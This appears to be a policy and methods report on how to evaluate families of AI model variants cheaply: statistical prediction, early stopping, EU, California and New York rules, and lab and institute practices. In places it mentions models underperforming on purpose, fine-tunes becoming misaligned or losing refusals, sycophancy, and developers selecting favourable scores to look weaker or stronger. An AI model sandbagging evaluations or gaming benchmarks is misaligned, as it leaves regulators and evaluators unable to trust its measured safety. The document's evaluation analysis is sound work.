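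The formula can also be used to estimate how much testing an evaluator could save on variants. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, the refusal profiles of two variants that differed only in the order of their training examples had a correlation of 0.984. Predictions that good would make an interval 82% narrower. After a change of safety data, the correlation was 0.558, which would make the interval only 17% narrower. These correlations exclude random variation in the answers, so the real savings would be smaller. The evaluator doesn't need to know in advance how well the parent predicts the variant, because this can be measured from the real answers.

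### When few results are shared

CollabEval needs a table in which different models have answered the same questions, and public results often don't provide one. In the Every Eval Ever collection, 59% of all pairs of models have no benchmark in common. Helm, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses*, get around this by comparing answers to similar questions. Their measure of how alike models *i* and *j* are is

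*A* = Σ *k*(*q*, *q*′) × *r*(*xᵢ*, *xⱼ*) / Σ *k*(*q*, *q*′)

where the sums run over every pairing of a question *q* that one model answered with a question *q*′ that the other answered. The weight *k* is high when the questions are similar, and *r* measures how similar the answers are. Two models that solved different quadratic equations can therefore still be compared. The method places all the models on a map according to these similarities and predicts a model's score from its five nearest neighbours.

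The researchers tested the method on 93 models from HELM and 45 from Every Eval Ever. For each target model, they left out the other models from the same developer. The table gives average errors in points when each model had answered only one or eight questions per task.

| Method | HELM, 1 question | HELM, 8 questions | Every Eval Ever, 1 question | Every Eval Ever, 8 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
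| Plain sampling | 29.2 | 9.2 | 22.4 | 8.1 |
| Similar answers | 13.7 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| Both combined | 12.6 | 7.3 | 6.8 | 5.0 |

The analysis excluded models from the target's own developer, so the results show that different developers' models can help predict one another. But the sample could still have included another developer's fine-tune of the same base model, so the results don't prove that models from separate lineages can help predict one another.

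The method also works when a model has answered no questions from the task. With only ten models in the HELM table, combining it with ordinary matrix completion cut the average error from 13.9 to 12.0 points. With all 93, the error fell only from 10.5 to 10.0, and Helm and colleagues found no significant difference between the two methods' per-task errors. These errors are too large for a release decision, but the predictions could help an evaluator decide which systems to test first.

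### Choosing the reference models

All these methods need some models with extensive results. Fisch and colleagues compared three ways of choosing them, with the new model answering half the questions. Choosing at random gave the most precise estimates, and choosing only the lowest-scoring models gave the least precise. Larger sets of models also improved precision. The poor result for weak models agrees with Zhang and colleagues' findings. A random set probably does well because it covers a wide range of ability.

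Most models on Hugging Face are adaptations of a few popular ones, so a random sample from it is very different from a random sample from a leaderboard. An evaluator choosing reference models from such a collection should first spread the choice across lineages, or across models that are far apart according to PhyloLM. The evaluator also needs to include recent, strong models and keep updating the set. For a particular fine-tune, the obvious reference model to add is its parent.

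A reference set can require a lot of extra testing if the evaluator has to build it. Suppose ten reference models each need a full test, and each later test then needs 45% of the questions instead of 60%. Each later test saves 15% of a full test, so the evaluator would have to run 67 of them to make up for the ten full tests. The reference set is much easier to justify if the results already exist, or if the evaluator would have tested the ten models anyway.

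### Stopping a test early

An evaluator can also save money by making fewer repeat runs. Evaluators usually fix the number of runs in advance, although some results become precise much sooner than others. *Optimal stopping*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), introduces optstop, a free tool that determines during a test when to stop. The tool tracks a credible interval, the range that probably contains the true score, for each task and for each combination of model and benchmark.

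The tool stops the test early if the interval becomes narrower than a width the evaluator has chosen, or if the interval has almost stopped shrinking. Otherwise, the test runs to its planned end. The accompanying paper, *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), describes both stopping rules in more detail. The tasks must come in random order, because a run of easy or hard tasks at the start could distort the result.

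UK AISI tried optstop with three kinds of scoring and three levels of model performance. It saved between 57% and 97% of the planned trials without affecting the score estimates. These percentages depend heavily on how many trials the evaluator planned. If trials are independent, a 95% interval ten points wide takes about 384 trials when the success rate is 50% and about 73 when it is 5%. Stopping there saves 62% and 93%, respectively, of a planned 1,000 trials, but only 4% and 82% of a planned 400. AISI notes that evaluations with fewer planned trials save less.

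Early stopping doesn't depend on one system resembling another, so it is as useful for a new lineage as for a variant. It reduces the number of attempts without shortening any of them. This matters because AISI has found that limiting an agent's computation often makes it look less capable than it is.

### Rare failures

The main objection to relying on the prediction studies is that they measure errors in average scores, and dangerous failures may be too rare to affect an average. An error of 4.6 points is tolerable on a score of 60%, but with an error that large, evaluators could not tell whether a model gives dangerous help in one answer in a thousand or one in fifty.

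No experiment described here directly tests whether these methods can predict rare failures, but there is some indirect evidence. Zeng and Papailiopoulos warn that running a benchmark can reveal where a model fails even when its score is predictable. A benchmark listed only as "Safety" is among the five most weakly linked to their general-capability factor, though this is weak evidence because even the weakest link was nearly half as strong as the strongest. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, runs on the same data differed far more in refusal failures than in benchmark averages, which suggests that a good prediction of capability is of little use for predicting refusals.

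The correction formula supports the same conclusion. If a new model fails on a request that every reference model handles safely, the reference results don't help predict the failure, and the correlation for failures of that kind is close to zero. CollabEval then does no better than plain sampling. If 1% of requests cause the failure, a random sample of 50 will miss it 61% of the time, and an evaluator needs 299 requests to have a 95% chance of finding it.

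Early stopping carries a similar risk. Suppose the evaluator starts with no view about the failure rate and stops once the 95% interval is less than ten points wide. The test would end after 34 trials without a failure, but 71% of the time that many trials would miss a failure with a 1% chance per trial. AISI recognises this danger, and optstop requires more data when the estimated success rate falls below 1%. "Success" there may mean completing a dangerous task. If a refusal test counts each refusal as a success, a rare harmful answer leaves the success rate above 99% and the safeguard as AISI describes it would not apply, so the evaluator should count the harmful answers instead.

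Some rare failures are predictable because related systems share them, so an evaluator looking for failures can start by testing a system on the requests that related systems failed. The evaluator should leave these results out of any estimate of average performance, because the confidence intervals are valid only for requests chosen at random.

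## How laws, laboratories and test institutes group variants

Regulators and developers already decide which versions count as the same model, test some of them and apply the results to the rest, mostly without using a statistical model. Most of their rules are meant for release decisions, so a good rule requires a new test whenever a variant's behaviour has changed in a way that matters.

### What counts as one model in the European Union

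The European Union's AI Act reserves its strictest duties, including model evaluations, for developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The law presumes a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the Act. They don't bind developers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

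Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* quotes the EU Commission guidelines' definition of a model's lifecycle, which "starts with the large pre-training run" and includes later development that builds on it. Under an earlier draft, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines*, a developer who spent more than a third of the original training compute on changing its own model would have created a new one. The final version applies the one-third threshold only to modifications by others. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the original developer's later work never counts as a new model.

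In EU terms, a model is roughly a lineage without the versions that outsiders make. Chang and colleagues' experiment only partly supports this boundary. Variants of one pretraining run refused more similar sets of requests than separate runs did, but new safety data changed a model's refusals more than a new pretraining run did, even though only the new run would produce a new model in law.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice partly makes up for this. Independent experts wrote it, and a developer who signs it can use it to show compliance with the Act. For risk assessment, its Safety and Security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*) defines "model" as all the versions that together create the risk. These include the most advanced versions, the same versions with few or no safeguards, and widely used ones, which is a sensible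 way to choose variants.

Signatories must also update their risk report if they have reason to think the report's case for the model's safety no longer holds. Reasons can include further post-training, new tools and more computing power when the model runs. When a developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before putting the changed version on the market. It may reuse parts of the old assessment that "are still appropriate", and it decides for itself which parts those are.

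### When someone else modifies the model

Other companies that modify a model take on a provider's duties only if they make a "significant change" to its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the Commission judges this case by case, but generally presumes a significant change if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For companies that don't know the original figure, *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (Future of Life Institute) gives fixed thresholds of a third of 10²³ operations for general-purpose models and a third of 10²⁵ for those with systemic risk.

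Very few variants come close to the threshold. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the amount of training data, so if the model's size is unchanged, a modifier reaches the threshold by training on a third as much data as the original developer used. For a model pretrained on 15 trillion tokens, that is 5 trillion tokens. Betley and colleagues made GPT-4o broadly misaligned by training it on 6,000 examples. Even at 1,000 tokens each, they would total 6 million tokens, about a millionth of the threshold.

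Post-training one of Chang and colleagues' models took about 4% as much processor time as pretraining it, so the change of safety data that halved the refusal rate used at most an eighth of the compute needed to cross the threshold. The further training that separates the mathematics model Llemma from Llama 2 amounted to 37.5% of Llama 2's pretraining, which would just cross the threshold if a single developer had done all the work. Compute measures how much training a variant has had, but it is a poor guide to how far the variant's safety has changed.

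The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the high threshold lets most developers build on existing models without a heavy regulatory burden. Even those who cross it have to document only their own changes and new training data. The threshold determines who has to provide documentation, so evaluators shouldn't treat it as evidence that smaller modifications are safe.

Some responsibility for outsiders' variants stays with the original developer. Under the Code, signatories must test how well their safeguards survive attacks, including hostile fine-tuning. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories, but not Meta or Alibaba, whose Qwen models have the most recorded derivatives. Developers who don't sign can comply with the Act in other ways. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties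 with fines since 2 August 2026, but models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### "Similarly safe or safer" models

The Code also contains a formal rule for carrying results from one model to another. It applies to one risk at a time, such as help with cyberattacks, and starts with a safe reference model. To qualify as a reference for that risk, a model must meet three conditions:

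1. It was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025, or it has been through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the EU's AI Office has the report.
2. The signatory knows enough about its design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the signatory's own models, and for others only if the signatory has all the information a full assessment would need, including the weights.
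3. There is no other good reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

A new model may count as "similarly safe or safer" if:

1. The signatory foresees no materially different way for the model to cause the harm.
2. The model scores no higher than the reference on up-to-date, lightweight benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. Small gains don't count if they bring no material increase in risk.
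3. There are no known differences that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and no other reason to think it has risen.

Published copies of the Code word these last two conditions differently. The PDF dated 10 July 2025 lists architecture and affordances, such as access to tools, among the differences to consider. The web copy in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* omits architecture and affordances but requires the benchmarks to measure both general ability and ability specific to the risk.

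For that risk, a model that meets the conditions doesn't need independent external evaluation before release, and its developer doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access after release. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly report that the Code otherwise requires for its most capable models. A similarly safe model needs no public summary of its report. The developer must still carry out the internal assessment and explain in its report to the AI Office how both models meet the conditions.

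If the reference model stops qualifying, for example because new evidence shows that its risks are unacceptable, the signatory has six months to find another reference model or complete the work it skipped under the exemption. During that time, the new model can remain in use without an external evaluation.

The benchmark condition makes sense for dangerous knowledge, because if a strong model can't help someone plan an attack, a weaker version probably can't either. But a low capability score doesn't show that a model will refuse harmful requests. Han and Takahashi compared eleven public fine-tunes with their official parents and found that knowledge and reasoning scores had fallen in all of them. All eleven would therefore probably pass a test based only on whether the new model scores higher. Yet one of them, the programming model Sushi-Coder, had become much worse at resisting harmful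 requests.

Only the condition about known differences would catch a variant like Sushi-Coder. A developer who hasn't run a refusal test could sincerely report knowing of no differences. The experiments on emergent misalignment and subliminal learning produced changes that few people would have foreseen from the training data. A short test of refusals and general attitudes on both models would reveal many of the differences that developers would otherwise miss, with little effort.

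Even the "lightweight" benchmark comparison can require thousands of questions. Suppose two models each answer about 70% of 500 questions correctly. The difference between their scores then has a standard error of 2.9 percentage points, which is not negligible. Reducing it to one point would take about 4,200 questions, or fewer if both models answer the same ones. The Code asks signatories to allow a wide enough safety margin for such errors but does not specify a number.

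The Code requires the developer to know the reference model well but doesn't require the two models to be related, so a developer could choose its previous flagship even if the new model comes from a separate pretraining run. However, Chang and colleagues found that many requests that reliably got past one model did not reliably get past a model from a separate run on the same data. Evaluators who accept a reference from another lineage should therefore repeat the search for failures, even if they reuse the capability results.

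A chain of comparisons could also let risk drift upwards. Once a similarly safe model has completed its own assessment and the AI Office has received its report, it can become the reference for the next release. If each of ten releases scores one point higher for risk than the last, and the developer treats each increase as immaterial, the tenth scores ten points above the model that outsiders tested. Comparing every release with the last externally evaluated model would prevent this, but the Code doesn't require it.

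The rule may matter more as the number of covered models grows. The Code assumes that 5 to 15 developers would fall under the chapter, and it cites estimates that hundreds of models could exceed 10²⁵ operations within a few years. Outside evaluators couldn't examine that many in depth. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, so a single team working on one model at a time could evaluate about a dozen a year.

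### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model "or a substantially modified version" of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise in the report their assessment of catastrophic risks and the role of any outside evaluators.

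The law doesn't define "substantially modified", but it requires large developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide when a modification is substantial enough to report. This avoids a crude compute threshold and lets a developer use behaviour as the criterion, for example by treating any clear fall in refusals as substantial. But a developer can also choose a criterion that few of its releases will meet. Different definitions would make companies' reports hard to compare, since one company might publish results for a fine-tune that another would leave out.

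California adds the compute used for later fine-tuning and other material modifications to that of the original training run. A small change can therefore take a model that is already close to 10²⁶ operations over that threshold, whereas in the EU a modifier's own compute has to exceed a third of the original. It is less clear how California's total applies to someone who fine-tunes another company's frontier model.

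New York revised its RAISE Act to follow California's law closely, and the Act takes effect in January 2027. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 had an extra clause, under which a model distilled from a frontier model would also have counted as a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. Such a clause covers even student models that start from random weights and so belong to no existing lineage. The $5 million minimum would still have excluded the many small distilled models that people can run on their own machines.

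### How laboratories reuse their own results

The Code allows a joint report to the AI Office when one model's assessment can't be understood without another's. Developers also publish system cards that describe how they tested a model, and one card often covers several products. Anthropic's 2026 card, for example, covers both Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. If the two differ only in their safeguards, as their successors do, the shared capability tests should run without the stricter safeguards, which could hide what the model can do.

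OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 (2025) treats the safety results for GPT-5-thinking as strong proxies for GPT-5-thinking-pro, a setting of the same model that runs several lines of reasoning in parallel. OpenAI therefore did not repeat its safety evaluations for the second setting. This is plausible for what the model refuses, since the weights are the same. It is riskier for capabilities, because the extra computation is meant to improve performance. GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3, for example, varied widely with its reasoning effort. A developer who wants to test one setting on behalf of all should therefore test dangerous capabilities at the strongest one.

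When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 (2025), an update of Claude Opus 4, its policy required a full assessment only if a model was "notably more capable" than the last one assessed. This meant either a gain equivalent to four times as much effective training compute or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Opus 4.1 met neither condition, but Anthropic ran many of the tests anyway. The six-month limit guards against drift over a series of small updates. However, both criteria concern capability, so they would miss an update that made a model less careful without changing how capable it was.

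A stronger model's results can safely be applied to a smaller sibling only if the stronger model falls below a danger threshold. The smaller one then probably does too, provided it has no special training in the dangerous subject. If the stronger model exceeds the threshold, the smaller one could fall on either side. This reasoning doesn't extend to character. In Keough's audit, Google's Pro and Flash models switched order on sycophancy between generations, so one model's result couldn't be used in place of the other's.

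### Testing an extreme version of an open model

A company that keeps its weights private can test most of the versions people will use. Once it publishes the weights, it loses control over what others make from them. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tried to address this by creating an extreme variant itself. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers trained the larger model to be as capable as they could make it in two dangerous fields, then compared it with existing open and closed models. The variant stayed below OpenAI's threshold for "High" capability, which contributed to the decision to release the models.

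The reasoning is that if the most dangerous variant a skilled team can produce is acceptable, every ordinary variant should be too. One expensive test then replaces thousands of cheap ones. This is a far better use of money than testing a random sample of published fine-tunes, which would be unlikely to include the one version that somebody had deliberately made dangerous.

The result is a bound only for the methods and budget that the researchers used. Someone with better training data or more computing power could go further, and new methods may appear years after the weights are public. The study also measured capability in two fields, and it can't rule out that a model fine-tuned on harmless data will flatter its users or handle tools carelessly. Those faults don't require the skill that the extreme variant was built to have, so evaluators still need to test ordinary variants to find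 them.

### How test institutes choose models

The UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, said in a 2024 account of its methods that it could not test every released model. It chose models by their estimated risk of harmful capabilities, using criteria such as training compute and how accessible the model would be. These criteria tend to select each major developer's flagship and rarely a fine-tune, because fine-tuning adds little compute. They suit a search for dangerous new capabilities but would miss a popular variant that had lost its safeguards.

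A study from the AI Security Institute offers a cheap way to cover some of the variants left out. The researchers applied item response theory, a method from educational testing, to the results of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. In the method's simplest common form, the probability that a model passes an item is

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

where θ is the model's position on a scale, such as how strictly it refuses, *b* is the item's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the item separates models above and below that difficulty. An item gives information in proportion to *P*(1 − *P*), which is highest when the model has an even chance of passing. An item with a 95% chance of a pass gives only about a fifth as much. An adaptive test therefore estimates θ after every answer and next asks the item whose result is hardest to guess.

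Three factors, which the researchers describe as refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained most of the variation between models. About ten adaptively chosen items were enough for several individual benchmarks, which cut the cost of testing by 97% to 99%. The method could also detect simple attempts to underperform on purpose and whether a provider had changed the model behind its service.

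At that price an evaluator could screen hundreds of variants for the cost of a few full tests. This would place each variant on a known scale, but like any short test it would probably miss rare failures. A variant with a new kind of fault may also not fit the pattern seen in older models. The test is best for deciding which variants need a full evaluation.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has chosen models partly by country. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models, R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, alongside four American ones. By DeepSeek's descriptions, all three descend from the same pretraining run, that of DeepSeek-V3. Testing all three therefore gives little more information about Chinese AI as a whole than testing one. With an intraclass correlation of 0.5, roughly what Han and Takahashi's public fine-tunes suggest, they would count as 1.5 independent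 systems. But CAISI was evaluating one developer's products, and testing successive releases is reasonable for that purpose because users may have any of the three.

Outside reviewers often choose one model from each company. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), part of a comparison of eight developers, lists a single flagship for each, such as GPT-5 for OpenAI and Qwen3-Max for Alibaba. This covers a wide range of companies, which helps in comparing their practices, but readers learn little from it about the variants in use, since Alibaba offers Qwen3-Max only as a service and outsiders have built their derivatives on Alibaba's open models.

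### Picking the best of many variants

Choosing which variant's scores to publish can distort a comparison as much as choosing which variants to test. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, people compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few large developers had tested many private variants there and published only the scores they chose. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4.

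If a developer tests *N* variants whose measured scores follow a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ, the expected highest score is μ + *e*σ, where *e* depends only on *N*.

| Variants tested | *e* | Expected gain if σ is 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 5.6 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 11.6 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15.4 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20.0 points |

The gain occurs even if no variant is better than the others. If all 27 are identical and their scores differ only because different people voted, the top scorer will still look 20 points better than it is. When Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model under different names, the copies scored 17 points apart.

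Usually the variants also differ in quality. If the real differences have a standard deviation of τ and the voting noise has a standard deviation of *s*, then σ² = τ² + *s*², and on average only τ²/σ² of the winner's lead is real. If τ and *s* are both 10 points, σ is 14.1, and the best of 27 variants would appear about 28 points above average but really be about 14 above it. Collecting fresh votes for the chosen variant after release removes the false half of the lead.

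In April 2025 Meta's Llama 4 Maverick took second place on the leaderboard with an experimental version tuned for conversation, but Meta released a different version to the public. The leaderboard's operators later added the public version, which ranked far lower, and changed their policies. They disputed parts of Singh and colleagues' analysis and defended testing before release as useful to developers and users. They also pointed out that votes keep coming in after a model is published, which corrects chance errors in its early score. These later votes cannot help if the tested variant is never released.

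The same arithmetic affects the EU's benchmark condition, where a developer benefits from a low score. If ten versions are equally capable and each answers 500 questions, the lowest score will be about three points below their true score. A developer could then present a model as weaker than its reference when it isn't. Reporting how many versions were tested and retesting the chosen one on new questions would remove most of the advantage in both cases.

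### Three older ways of testing a group through its members

For decades, other industries have grouped similar products for testing. In the United States, an engine manufacturer sorts its engines into families with similar expected emissions and tests a representative of each. Drug companies use bracketing, described in the international guideline ICH Q1D, to test only the extremes of a product range for stability. Chemical companies use test results for one substance to predict the toxicity of another with a similar structure, a method called read-across.

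| | Engine families | Bracketing | Read-across under EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who justifies the grouping | The manufacturer, to the Environmental Protection Agency | The drug company, to the medicines regulator | The company registering the chemical, to the European Chemicals Agency |
| Which member is tested | The engine most likely to exceed the emission limits | The extremes, such as the lowest and highest strengths | One or more similar substances with good data |
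| What ends the exemption | The model year ends, or a change to the engine affects its emissions | The tested products turn out not to be the extremes | The agency rejects the argument and requires new tests |

Bracketing shows how much testing such a rule can save. Suppose a tablet comes in three strengths and three bottle sizes, and the company must test three batches of each combination. A full study covers 27 cases. Bracketing covers 12, because it tests only the lowest and highest strengths in the smallest and largest bottles. If the extremes differ in stability, the company must assume that everything in between is no more stable than the least stable extreme.

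The method is valid only if the company can show that it has found the true extremes. Bottle size alone may not identify them, because air and moisture do more damage when the bottle has more surface per tablet. Engine testing relies on a similar physical argument. Older US rules for off-road diesel engines required manufacturers to test the engine that injected the most fuel per stroke, since burning more fuel generally produces more pollution.

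Read-across needs a reason why the substances behave alike, such as a shared breakdown product or a steady trend along a series, but it doesn't always need a worst member. A similar structure isn't enough, because a small change in structure can cause a large change in effect, which chemists call an "activity cliff". Fine-tuning can produce the same kind of jump, as training on insecure code did in GPT-4o.

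All three practices put the burden of proof on the company, as the EU's rule does. Engine certificates also expire, so a manufacturer has to apply for a new one every model year, though it can reuse old test data if nothing relevant has changed. A similarly safe AI model has no comparable deadline, and its developer can even avoid the six-monthly report.

### Whether AI variants have a known worst member

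Some kinds of variant have a natural order. Compression errors grow as the number of bits falls, so an evaluator could test the original and the most compressed copy, then assume that the copies in between are no worse than the worse of those two. This is close to the drug companies' method, and the evaluator would not have to test every format in a model gallery. Few studies have compared answers request by request, so the evidence for this approach is still thin. For dangerous capabilities, a developer can try to build the worst variant, as OpenAI did.

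Fine-tuned variants have no such order. Among Han and Takahashi's models, Aegis-SFT-DPO, whose name suggests safety training, and Sushi-Coder lost the most resistance to harmful requests. The model trained on harmful data and the one with its refusals removed both lost little, though an evaluator would probably have picked one of them as the worst.

Which variant is worst also depends on the property being measured. Qwen3-1.7B-FC was the best of its group at resisting harmful requests and the worst at accepting harmless ones. A drug can have a least stable version because stability can be measured on a single scale. To bracket a model lineage, an evaluator would need a separate pair of extremes for every property that matters, and would have to run a quick test on many variants to find them.
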